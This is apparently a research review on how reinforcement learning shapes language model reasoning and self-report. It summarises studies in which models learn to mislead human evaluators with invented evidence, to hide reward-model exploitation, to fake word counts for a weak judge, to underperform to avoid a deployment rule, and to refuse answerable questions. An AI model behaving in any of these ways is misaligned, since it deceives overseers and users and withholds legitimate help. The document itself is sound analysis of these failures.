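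The same group proposes a remedy that changes when people give feedback. A customer who rates the conversation straight away doesn't yet know whether the television has the right display. If the researchers first simulate what happens after the purchase and then ask for a rating, a false promise is less likely to earn reward. They report that this greatly reduced the problem.

### Teaching a model to persuade its evaluators

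Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF also makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. They are a different team from Wen, Liu and colleagues, who studied verifiable rewards. In one task, the model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

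For the story questions, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B against two reward models in separate runs. One reward model was trained on judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For programming, they found that people usually judged programs by running a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest. They then paid people to judge the results, allowing three minutes for each argument and ten for each program.

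| Training reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate before | Evaluators' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Story questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The answers themselves barely became more accurate. With the reward model for arguments, evaluators accepted wrong answers 65.1% of the time after RLHF, up from 41.0%. For programs, the increase was 18.3 percentage points. On the story questions, the trained models invented evidence or selected it misleadingly. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests but failed others.

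Other researchers later inspected the code and found that it cut the stories to about 480 tokens during training, from an average of about 5,000. They estimated that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the shortened text. The reward models were given none of the story, so they could score how convincing an argument sounded but could not check it. About a third of the programming problems were also incomplete.

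The critics reran the story experiment with the general reward model. They supplied the full stories, switched to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern didn't return. So the shortened stories alone don't explain the original result, which also depended on the older model, the prompts or both. The critics didn't repeat the human evaluations, the run with the other reward model, or the programming training.

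The original team replied that the stories were missing by design, to imitate evaluators who don't have time to check a long text. They pointed out that popular RL software often shortens inputs, and that they had neither prompted the model to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception. They still describe the result as unintended.

The study still shows that rewarding plausibility can teach a model to give plausible answers. It doesn't reliably show how often this happens in well-built RLHF, where the model and the reward model would normally have the text they need. It is even weaker as an example of a model's reasoning and answer disagreeing. A model that never saw the relevant passage has no correct answer for a habit to override, so many of its wrong answers reflect missing knowledge. This objection applies less to the programming results, since most of those problems were complete.

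### Habits that spread

Removing one rewarded feature can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO against a reward model and subtracted points for every 100 tokens. The responses became shorter, but the model also answered open trivia questions more confidently and less accurately. Confidence and accuracy did not change in runs without the length penalty, so the penalty caused the change.

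Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, didn't change. The model may have kept its knowledge and learned a worse way of answering open questions, but multiple choice is also the easier format. The study includes a proof that no score on a fixed set of responses can show whether a bias has disappeared or moved. To tell the difference, developers have to sample from the newly trained model and measure several features at once.

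A habit can also spread to prompts on which it never earned reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a growing number of goblins and gremlins in ChatGPT's metaphors to an optional "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. During RL, OpenAI used a separate reward to encourage the personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other responses to the same problem.

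OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but as creature words became more common with that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Unlike a misplaced 48, a misplaced goblin usually brought no penalty, so little confined the habit to that prompt.

Some of the model's responses later became examples for imitation training, and OpenAI found many creature words in the examples for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. A habit that begins with a reward can therefore reach a later model through imitation, which makes its origin hard to identify from the later model alone. OpenAI doesn't report a comparison run without the Nerdy reward, but the patterns in rewards and outputs match closely enough to make its explanation convincing.

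Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, studied a model with dozens of such habits. They reproduced an earlier experiment that trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and hide that it was doing so. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents describing 52 biases, such as higher scores for film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to favour responses that exploited these biases, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without RL sampling.

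The researchers left five biases out of the DPO stage, but the model began to exploit those too. The documents had already described them, so the model didn't have to discover them. Still, DPO must have strengthened something more general than a list of separate habits. One sparse autoencoder feature was active when the model cited populations, recommended films or told users to vote, and also when it processed the documents about the biases, which is consistent with a shared mechanism. But the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers didn't report switching it off to see whether the habits stopped.

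Before the last stage of training, the model could explain its habits when questioned. For example, it attributed its film recommendations to biases in the reward models used in RLHF. It had learned this explanation from the documents, so its answers aren't evidence that models can normally trace their habits to their training. A model's habits and its account of them can change separately. When the researchers then trained the model to conceal the explanation, its admissions fell to nearly zero, but it kept exploiting the biases at about the same rate.

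### Rewarding an honest report

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a second output, called a confession, after its answer. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed and reports whether it followed them. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and admits it can earn both rewards.

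In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to score both a model's answers and its confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, but the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whether or not they had that many words. The judge's scores for the answers rose while their true accuracy fell. The confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

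*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the chances of reward to explain why a model may cheat on a task but confess honestly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge, so that fooling the judge earns more reward on average. A false confession might also succeed half the time, but an honest one is easier to write and check, because the model can point to the trick it used. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than 50% of the time, they earn more than false ones. This explanation depends on the failure being easy to demonstrate, so it should work better for a fake word count than for a subtle error that the model hasn't noticed.

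The results fit that prediction. Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average, and most of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion. The 4.4% is low partly because the denominator includes cases in which the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in a fifth of all cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those cases.

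Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to report a specific failure and less likely to say it was unsure. Results appeared to get worse on one test, in which the model could deliberately score badly to avoid a rule against deploying it. In most of these cases, it admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't explain why.

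The word-count experiment shows that a misleading answer habit and an accurate report can grow stronger together in the same model. The habit evidently didn't destroy the information the report depended on. But training rewarded the report separately, so the experiment can't show that ordinary RL leaves self-report intact. Sheshadri and colleagues' model shows how easily training can suppress self-report.

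A confession also comes after the answer, when the model can reread what it wrote. It might find a wrong word count only then, so an accurate confession doesn't prove that it knew about the error while writing. In OpenAI's published example, the written reasoning helps show what the model knew. Before starting the letter, the model wrote that exact counts would be hard and that it should approximate, but it then labelled the sentences as if the counts were exact.

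## Final answers that contradict the written reasoning

Written reasoning is hard to compare with a final answer mainly because its conclusion can be unclear. It often ends in a sentence, a list of possibilities or a change of mind, so researchers usually have a second language model, the judge, extract the conclusion and compare it with the final answer.

Most of the studies that follow a model through RL use vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a response that derives −11 but puts 10 in the box as its final answer.

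### What a judge counts as a contradiction

Jia and colleagues have the judge work in four steps. It extracts the conclusion of the reasoning, extracts the boxed answer (replacing an option letter with the option's content where it can), compares the two while ignoring differences such as a missing unit, and abstains if the model gave no valid answer. In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) use GPT-5 in a similar way but also count a response as inconsistent if its reasoning never reaches a conclusion.

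That rule can produce very high rates of inconsistency. After RL, the small model Qwen2-VL-2B was inconsistent on 100% of the questions in PuzzleVQA, a set of visual puzzles, although it answered 51% of them correctly. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models may write incomplete or empty reasoning. Skipping the reasoning is a fault, but a different one from deriving 24 and answering 48.

Judges also make mistakes. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VIDEOP2R*, had people extract the answers from the reasoning in 400 multiple-choice responses. The annotators agreed with each other 95% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 96.5% accurate on the same task. Cao and colleagues trained a much smaller classifier to imitate GPT-5's verdicts, and it matched them 97% of the time on puzzles but only 81% on mathematics.

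Jia and colleagues found two recurring errors when they checked their judge's verdicts by hand. Some questions print the options inside the image, so a judge that reads only text can't match "B" to the shape chosen in the reasoning. Some responses give a provisional answer and later correct it in a few words, and the judge may treat the provisional answer as the conclusion.

A judge that is wrong 3.5% of the time could report contradictions in 3.5% of responses from a model that never contradicts itself. Rates of a few percent are therefore weak evidence of contradictions on their own. A rise of ten or more percentage points is harder to attribute to judge error, unless RL also made the reasoning harder for the judge to read.

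### Rates before and after RL

Three studies measured the same models, or closely related ones, before and after RL that rewarded final answers. One of them, *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models*, introduces a training method called ACRE, and the table refers to the paper by that name.

| Study and test | Starting model | Contradictions before RL | Contradictions after RL |
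|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, multiple-choice | Instruction-tuned | 5.9% | 20.4% |
| Jia and colleagues, open-ended | Instruction-tuned | 1.8% | 14.7% |
| ACRE, MathVista (visual mathematics) | Trained on example reasoning | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| ACRE, MMVU (expert questions about videos) | Trained on example reasoning | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues, video questions | Trained on example reasoning | Under 5% | 16% or more |

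All three studies found more contradictions after RL, but they differ on how common contradictions were before it. In the ACRE experiments, the imitation-trained version of Video-R1, a video model, gave answers consistent with its reasoning only 82.3% of the time on MMVU. GRPO then lowered this to 79.7%, so most of the contradictions were there before RL. Jiang and colleagues also tested an imitation-trained Video-R1 and found contradictions in fewer than 5% of responses. The two studies used different judges, and perhaps different questions, so the size of RL's effect on this model is uncertain.

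The drop in consistency on MMVU is also small given how few responses people checked. When they judged 50 of the responses, they found 86% consistent before GRPO and 82% after it, a difference of two responses.

Jia and colleagues provide the strongest evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ViRL, a set of image problems, and tested it on 2,500 questions from five benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of responses that were both correct and consistent rose only from 47.3% to 47.4%. During training, this share had peaked at about 51% after 20 to 30 steps. Contradictions then rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. It seems that the model first learned useful reasoning, and that its answers later followed that reasoning less often.

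Adding a reward for better reasoning to the same training reduced contradictions to about 3%. The runs with and without this reward used the same starting model, problems and algorithm, so the reward made the difference, and longer training can't by itself explain the increase in contradictions.

RL on final answers doesn't always have this effect. When Jia and colleagues trained the same starting model on GSM8K, a set of text-only school arithmetic problems, contradictions on the image benchmarks fell from 5.0% to 3.4% and accuracy rose. Training it on ViRL instead raised contradictions to 8.2%. The two datasets differ in too many ways to identify the cause. One possibility is that careful reasoning nearly always leads to the labeled answer on school arithmetic, so the model is rewarded for giving the answer its reasoning reaches. On image problems, the model may misdescribe the picture,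 which makes its reasoning a worse guide to the rewarded answer.

Cao and colleagues followed four Qwen models through RL on perception, mathematics and puzzle tasks, and had GPT-5 judge about 719,000 responses from early, middle and late in training. Contradictions between the reasoning and the final answer persisted throughout training and often became more common. The study did not measure how common they were before RL, because even the early snapshots had already had some RL training.

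### Which side is right when they disagree

If RL teaches a model to bypass faulty reasoning and give the rewarded answer, then when the two contradict each other, the final answer should usually be better than the one the reasoning implied. Cao and colleagues did find that, among contradictory responses, the final answer was correct more often than the conclusion of the reasoning. This resembles the Claude Opus 4.5 cases in which the model apparently recognised a question and gave the right answer despite its written reasoning.

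The ACRE paper reports that after RL, 18.4% of Video-R1's responses on MMVU had correct reasoning and a wrong answer, while only 2.5% had wrong reasoning and a correct answer. Correct reasoning with a wrong answer gets no reward in training when the labels are correct, so the reward can't have favoured it directly. The paper suggests that models learn shortcuts, such as preferring certain option positions. Such a shortcut could increase reward on the training questions but lead to wrong answers on new ones, even when the reasoning is correct.

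The figures from Jia and colleagues fall between these. After RL, about 19% of responses were contradictory, and only about a third of those had the right answer. On multiple-choice questions, the model usually reasoned to one option but boxed the letter of another. On open-ended questions, it usually derived one result but boxed a different number that it hadn't derived.

So a better answer isn't a reliable sign that a contradiction came from RL training. The selection account holds that RL strengthens routes the model already had to an answer. This is consistent with both patterns, because a strengthened shortcut may give a right or wrong answer to a new question. None of these studies traced the contradictory answers to a route inside the model.

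### Refusing after finding the answer

A refusal can also contradict the reasoning. In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions from retrieved documents, cite those documents, and refuse when the documents don't contain an answer. Asked who had scored the most goals in world football, one model reasoned that the answer was Josef Bican with 805 goals and named its sources. Its final answer was an apology for not finding an answer in the search results.

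The training makes this kind of habit easy to learn. Half of the questions in its second stage were unanswerable, and a refusal on those earned up to 1 point for closely matching a stock sentence. A model that refuses an answerable question loses the points for answering, but it can earn the refusal points with the same sentence on every unanswerable one. Sim and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to refuse without learning the reasoning that would justify refusing.

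(A faulty label could also be involved. If the training data wrongly marked a question as unanswerable, refusing would earn the reward even when the documents held the answer. The published example doesn't include the label.)

To discourage the mismatch, they added a reward based on how strongly the reasoning entailed, or supported the truth of, the decision to answer or refuse, as scored by a separate model. Training with this reward raised agreement between reasoning and decision by 8% on average compared with training without it. But the overall score, which combines correctness, appropriate refusals and citations, fell in five of six comparisons, by 1.2% on average. They didn't report how often the mismatch occurred before RL.

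### Rewards for agreement

Several groups have added similar rewards to GRPO. In *OS-Oracle* (2025), a model that judges proposed actions in a graphical interface gets a point when its reasoning and verdict are both favourable or both unfavourable. According to *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO-CARE uses a reference model to estimate how consistent the reasoning and the answer are.

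ACRE uses no judge during training. The model writes its reasoning and picks an option. The researchers then shuffle the options, give the model back its reasoning, and ask it to pick again. The table shows the reward with their best settings, assuming the first answer also earns the usual 1 point if it is right. It leaves out points for format and length.

| First answer | Answer after shuffling | Consistency reward | Total |
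|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

When the first answer is right, a contradiction lowers the reward by only 0.1 points, though GRPO's rescaling can magnify that gap if every first answer in the group is right. The larger change is in the third row, where good reasoning is followed by a stray wrong answer. This would normally receive no reward, but here it receives 0.9 because the model can still recover the right answer from the reasoning. ACRE therefore works largely by rewarding reasoning that leads to the right answer on a second attempt.

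After ACRE, consistency on MMVU was 82.8%, about the same as before RL. Accuracy was 65.6%, compared with 60.8% after plain GRPO. In 74.6% of cases, the model gave the same answer after shuffling.

Plain GRPO had already improved that last figure, from 31.4% to 49.8%, while making the judge's measure of consistency worse. The likely reason is that the imitation-trained model often ended its reasoning with a phrase like "thus the answer is (C)". If the researchers move that option to position A, a model that copies the letter C from its reasoning chooses a different option and fails the test, even though its answer still follows from what the reasoning literally states.

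Jia and colleagues' extra reward compares correct responses with each other. A judge reads all the responses to a problem that reached the right answer and ranks them by the quality of their reasoning, with ties allowed. If *K* responses are right, and response *i* ranks above *b* of them and ties with *c*, its score is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i + \tfrac{1}{2}c_i}{K-1}$$

The extra reward is this score minus the average score of the correct responses. Suppose the judge ranks A first, B and C tied, and D last. Their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so their extra rewards are +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Adding the 1 point for a right answer gives totals of 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. Even the correct response with the worst reasoning earns more than a wrong one, which earns 0.

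This reward gave the best results of the four compared. The share of correct and consistent responses reached 54.7%, against 47.4% for rewarding the answer alone and 52.3% when the judge scored each response separately. The rewards from ranking also varied 38% less when the judges were run repeatedly on the same responses. A model trained to score individual reasoning steps kept contradictions from becoming much more common but didn't improve accuracy. Like the rubric rewards that reduced Miracle Steps, the ranking is based on valid reasoning as well as agreement with the answer.

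### Better reasoning or closer matching

A model rewarded for consistency between its reasoning and its answer can earn the reward by giving the answer its reasoning supports, or by writing reasoning that supports the answer it was going to give anyway. In the second case, the answer would depend on the reasoning no more than before, and there would no longer be a contradiction to reveal this.

Cao and colleagues' results show why this is a serious possibility. Their method, CORA, rewards a response according to the small classifier's estimate of whether the answer follows from the reasoning. On PuzzleVQA, it cut correct answers with inconsistent reasoning from 12.9% of responses to 2.9%, and raised correct answers with consistent reasoning from 62.6% to 73.6%. Total accuracy rose by only about one point, so the main change was that the reasoning agreed with the correct answers more often.

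In one of their examples, the model must say whether a traffic cone or a trailer is closer to the camera. The original model reasoned that the trailer was closer because the cone looked smaller, but then answered "traffic cone", which was correct. After CORA, the answer is the same, and the reasoning still describes the cone as smaller and the trailer as further back, but it now adds that the cone's "size and position suggest it is closer". This removes the contradiction, but looking smaller is not a good reason to think the cone is closer.

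On MathVision, a harder mathematics benchmark, consistent and correct responses rose from 9.1% to 15.5%, while consistent but wrong ones rose from 30.2% to 53.8%. Of the additional consistent responses, nearly four in five were wrong. (Some of this shift may come from responses that previously had no readable conclusion. The paper's main inconsistency rate for the original model, which leaves out responses that the judge couldn't evaluate, is 15.8%, far below the 61% implied by this breakdown.)

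Stronger pressure for consistency can reduce contradictions but also lower accuracy. CORA normally computes separate advantages for correctness and consistency. When Cao and colleagues instead added the two rewards, contradictions fell to about 1% or less on three of the five benchmarks. Accuracy was lower than CORA's on all five, and on three it was lower than with no consistency reward. They attribute the lower accuracy to late training, when most responses in a group are equally correct and differences in consistency dominate the advantage. Similarly, using GPT-4o-mini as the reward model on a perception benchmark reduced contradictions and produced more responses whose reasoning and answer agreed but were wrong.

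CORA improved accuracy in most of its comparisons, and both ACRE and Jia and colleagues' ranking reward improved average accuracy over plain GRPO. Writing reasoning to fit a fixed answer wouldn't raise accuracy, so these rewards probably improve some of the reasoning too. On open-ended questions, though, the ranking reward cut contradictions from 14.7% to 2.8% but had the same accuracy as the answer-only reward, 44.7%.

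Agreement alone can't separate the two explanations. Researchers would need to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes with it. ACRE's shuffling comes close, because it makes the model choose again from the same reasoning. But a model that recalls the answer and names it in the last line of its reasoning would pass. (Reasoning written to fit an answer already chosen is a large subject of its own.)

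### Correct reasoning under pressure from a user

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, studied contradictions that arise when a user keeps objecting to a correct answer. The model answers a question in round 0. In each of the next eight rounds, the user objects without offering new evidence and repeats the question, and the model can see the whole conversation so far. The eight objections, in random order, are "Are you sure?", a plain disagreement, an insult, an expression of hurt, an appeal to what most people think, a claim of expertise, and two messages that each push a particular wrong answer.

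They used 700 questions from each of three sources. MT-Consistency has general-knowledge questions with four options, MMLU-Pro has harder questions with up to ten options, and GSM8K has questions whose answer is a number. For every round, they recorded whether the reasoning reached the right answer and whether the model gave that answer.

| | Right answer given | Wrong answer given |
|---|---|---|
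| Reasoning reaches the right answer | The model holds its position | "Unfaithful capitulation" |
| Reasoning reaches a wrong answer | The answer is right in spite of the reasoning | Both have gone wrong |

In one case, Qwen3-32B was asked where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. After a single "Are you sure?", it again concluded in its reasoning that the answer was C, which was correct, but then gave D as its final answer.

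Their main measure covers questions that the model first answered correctly and later got wrong. It is the share of these questions in which the reasoning was still right in the round when the answer first became wrong. Qwen3-32B's reasoning can be turned on or off, so they could compare the two modes on the same questions. They also tested GPT-OSS-20B, which writes its reasoning in a separate channel, and Gemma-4-31B with its built-in thinking turned off and a prompt asking it to reason in its reply.

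| Model | Reasoning still right, MT-Consistency | Reasoning still right, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 34 of 67 flips (50.7%) | 20 of 40 (50.0%) |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 23 of 179 (12.8%) | 12 of 82 (14.6%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12 of 14 (85.7%) | 9 of 17 (52.9%) |
| Gemma-4-31B, reasoning in its reply | 4 of 21 (19.0%) | 2 of 9 (22.2%) |

The share stayed at 55.1% when Li and colleagues removed the options from MT-Consistency and asked for a short answer, so the effect isn't limited to choosing option letters. On GSM8K it was 32%, based on 25 flips. They point out that the answer to an arithmetic problem is usually the last step of the reasoning, which leaves less opportunity for the answer to contradict it.

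The counts support a weaker claim than their conclusion that thinking creates the gap between reasoning and answer. On MT-Consistency, turning thinking on raised the number of contradictory flips from 23 to 34, but it cut the other flips, in which the reasoning was also wrong or unclear, from 156 to 33. On MMLU-Pro, contradictory flips rose from 12 to 20 and the others fell from 70 to 20. The contradictory share of flips rises to 50% mostly because thinking prevents the other failures. Turning thinking off also removes the separate text in which a correct conclusion could remain when the final answer is wrong.

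The comparison between models is even weaker evidence. Li and colleagues suggest that contradictions depend on having a separate reasoning channel, which GPT-OSS has and Gemma lacked in this test. But they counted few flips and didn't run Gemma with its thinking on, so other differences between the models could explain the result.

Qwen3-32B also judged what the reasoning concluded. As an independent check, GPT-4o judged 100 of the contradictory cases. It extracted the same letter in 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and extracted a different letter in one. It never found the conclusion unclear when the reasoning and answer were both right, so the reasoning in contradictory cases was somewhat less decisive. Both judges read reasoning truncated to 6,000 characters, so they would have missed any later change in the conclusion.

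### The answer slot and a failed repair

Li and colleagues then measured Qwen3-32B's probabilities at the answer slot. In 84% of 80 contradictory cases, the correct letter was still the most probable, with a mean probability of 0.82. They conclude that the correct answer reaches the slot but something then overrides it, probably attention to the wrong letter the user suggested. The contradictions were concentrated in rounds where the user named a wrong option.

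These cases are hard to interpret, even though they seem to support the override account directly. Some may be unlucky draws, since the letter is sampled at random from the model's probabilities at the answer slot. Even when the reasoning and answer were both right, the correct letter had an average probability of 0.96, which leaves about a 1 in 25 chance of drawing a wrong letter.

The measured slot may also differ from the one where the model wrote its answer. The main test placed a fixed phrase after the reasoning, whereas in a normal response the model may write other words first. A version using the model's own opening words gave a similar result (86%). In 197 cases where the reasoning was wrong and the written answer was right, the model favoured the right letter at the measured slot only 1.5% of the time. So its preference there matched its reasoning whether the reasoning or the written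 answer was right, and did not predict the written answer. The safest reading is that Qwen3-32B would usually follow its reasoning if it had to answer at once.

Li and colleagues tested whether making the model follow its reasoning would help, by regenerating the answer to match the reasoning whenever the two disagreed. On MT-Consistency, the new answer corrected a mistake in 13% of these cases and introduced one in 56%, and overall accuracy fell by 2.6 points. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 19% and 35%, and accuracy fell by 1.7 points. On GSM8K, accuracy barely changed.

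Their explanation is that reasoning written under pressure mentions both the user's wrong option and the right one, and the model often picks up the wrong one when it rewrites its answer. Another, simpler reason may be that a rule that acts on every disagreement also acts when the reasoning is wrong and the answer is right, so following the reasoning makes the answer wrong. The slot test included more than twice as many of those cases as cases where the reasoning was right and the answer was wrong, which suggests that they aren't rare.

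Li and colleagues tested finished models, so their results don't show that RL caused the contradictions. Qwen3-32B uses the same weights with thinking on or off, so both modes reflect all its training. That training may include preference data, which can teach a model to give in to objections. Running the nine rounds on snapshots from before and after RL, as Jia and colleagues did with single questions, would show how much RL contributes to the contradictions.

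## Written reasoning that follows an answer already chosen

A model's written reasoning can agree with its final answer even if it didn't produce that answer. For example, a model could recall 48 from the wording of the triangle problem, then write a derivation that omits the halving step and arrives at 48. Because reading the reasoning and answer wouldn't reveal a conflict, researchers look for such cases by cutting the reasoning short, altering it, or altering the prompt, then checking whether the answer changes.

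### Stopping the reasoning and demanding an answer

In forced early answering, researchers cut off a model's finished reasoning after some step. They then add the marker that normally ends the reasoning and the opening of an answer, so the model has to answer at once. Repeating this after every step gives a list of provisional answers. If the list reads C, C, B, D, D, D, the answer last changed at the fourth step.

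In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked the provisional answers of four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B after every sentence of reasoning. In Qwen3-4B, the provisional answer changed on only 32% of questions, not counting brief flips. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

The percentage varies widely between tasks. The 32% seems to be an average over all questions, and the sample contained 1,000 questions about which software tool to use but only 500 maths problems. The table gives the figures for Qwen3-4B.

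| Task | Answer changed at least once | Not counting brief flips | Accuracy lost by answering without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 41.4% | 33.0% | 14.6 points |
| Maths problems | 80.6% | 76.5% | 60.3 points |
| Writing a search query | 46.5% | 37.0% | Not measured |
| Choosing a tool | 2.3% | 1.2% | Practically none |

So the paper's title fits tool choice well but mathematics badly. On harder tests, the answer also changed on most questions (64.5% in GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and 72.8% in the 2026 AIME). But 46% of the reasoning tokens on GPQA-Diamond came after the last change.

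Tokens written after the answer last changes aren't necessarily wasted, because until the model finishes, a later step might still change the answer. Datta and colleagues partly addressed this by training a probe to predict whether the current answer would match the final one. On maths problems, stopping when the probe was confident saved 836 tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, while stopping at random saved 952 tokens and lowered it by 21.8 points. The hidden states therefore contain some information about whether the answer has settled.

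On multiple-choice questions, the measure also records only the most probable option and not the model's confidence in it, so a model that goes from 30% to 99% confidence in C counts as never having changed its answer. With four options, even a random guess matches the final answer a quarter of the time.

### Signs of an early commitment

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared forced answers with two other ways of checking whether DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B had settled on an answer. A probe predicted the final answer from the model's hidden states, and another language model read the reasoning so far and reported whether the model had settled on an answer. The paper calls reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it weren't.

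On a corrected version of MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, long before a reader could. On GPQA-Diamond, all three predicted it poorly at first and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the reader's was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so hard questions don't always remove the gap.

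In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to say what "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted the final answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for the same pattern in nine open models on seven benchmarks. At each step, they counted a model as committed if the logit lens gave the correct answer's token a probability above 30%, and they checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps.

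The paper sorts 168,302 mismatches into overlapping types. The largest type, the "confabulated step", makes up 58.0% of them and is defined as a mismatch at which the lens reading changes by less than two percentage points. The paper interprets most of these steps as text written after the model has chosen its answer.

That interpretation is open to doubt because the lens reading tracks only the correct answer, so it cannot show when a model has committed to a wrong one. The reading also depends on what the model is about to write. In one response, Qwen2.5-14B derived a minimum value of 16 in one step and stated it in the next. The reading stayed at 0 during the first step and reached 1 only in the second. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the lens may be detecting commitment to a token rather than knowledge of the solution.

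The opposite mismatch can also occur, where the text gives the answer but the lens reading is low. An estimated 85% of confabulated steps came from responses where the model had *not* committed to an answer at least two steps before the text gave it, so it's unclear how much of the 58% reflects early decisions. In a closer look at 314 responses, the committed answer never changed during a confabulated step, but the definition of a confabulated step nearly guarantees this by requiring the lens reading to stay almost constant.

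The results on ProsQA, a test of planning routes through a graph, are especially hard to explain by early decisions. Agreement between the lens and the text was among the lowest on this test. Yet the models were over 94% accurate with reasoning and nearly always wrong without it, so they can't have settled on the right answer before they started writing.

Changing the text provides better evidence. Replacing confabulated steps with text from elsewhere lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. The final answer therefore seems to depend little on the content of the confabulated steps. But replacing a check that only confirmed a correct answer would also have little effect.

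Both studies mostly describe finished models, so they provide little evidence about what RL contributed. Li and colleagues did compare three Qwen2.5 models with versions that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Agreement between lens and text barely changed at 7B, rose by 5.6 points at 14B and fell by 10.6 at 32B. The training included imitating a stronger model's outputs, so even a consistent difference couldn't be attributed to RL.

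### Rewarding a known cue

Researchers can study RL's contribution directly by rewarding answers that depend on a chosen cue, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Do models say what they learn?* describes such an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model played a loan officer who had to analyse an application and then approve or reject it. The label was "approve" for every Canadian applicant and "reject" for every American, and the other details in the applications were random.

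Training used GRPO with eight responses per applicant. A correct recommendation earned 2 points, and following the required format earned up to 1 more. The content of the analysis did not affect the reward. The model learned the rule within about 150 steps and followed it for 99.5% of 2,000 new applicants.

After training, the model mentioned the applicant's nationality in 43.9% of responses, compared with 42.8% before, usually while summarising the application. It never gave nationality as a reason, but it judged the same finances differently depending on nationality. One applicant, aged 65, spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. When the application listed him as Canadian, the model described the deficit as a minor concern and the $5,000 loan as relatively small. When it listed him as American, the model said the loan was a significant part of his income and the risk of default was high.

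A further test suggests that the model's recommendation mostly follows from its written analysis, and that nationality has its effect earlier, by influencing which analysis the model writes. The researchers took 1,200 responses that didn't mention nationality, kept the reasoning fixed, swapped the nationality in the prompt, and had the model make its recommendation again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. If the model had decided by nationality and added the analysis afterward, more of them should have changed.

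This fits the selection account. The model could presumably write both lenient and strict assessments before training, and RL strengthened one kind for Canadians and the other for Americans. RL had little chance to strengthen an openly stated rule because, according to the post, the model wasn't writing one. In similar runs with other attributes, such as education or income, RL tended to modestly increase explicit use of an attribute if that use had correlated with correct answers before training, and to modestly reduce it if it had correlated with wrong ones.

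The post calls the work preliminary. It covers one small chat model, whose earlier training probably discouraged it from citing nationality, and a rule simple enough to follow without reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) is the better-known study of whether models admit to using hints. Boppana and colleagues cite it as showing that RL makes reasoning more faithful at first, but that the improvement levels off before the reasoning is fully faithful.

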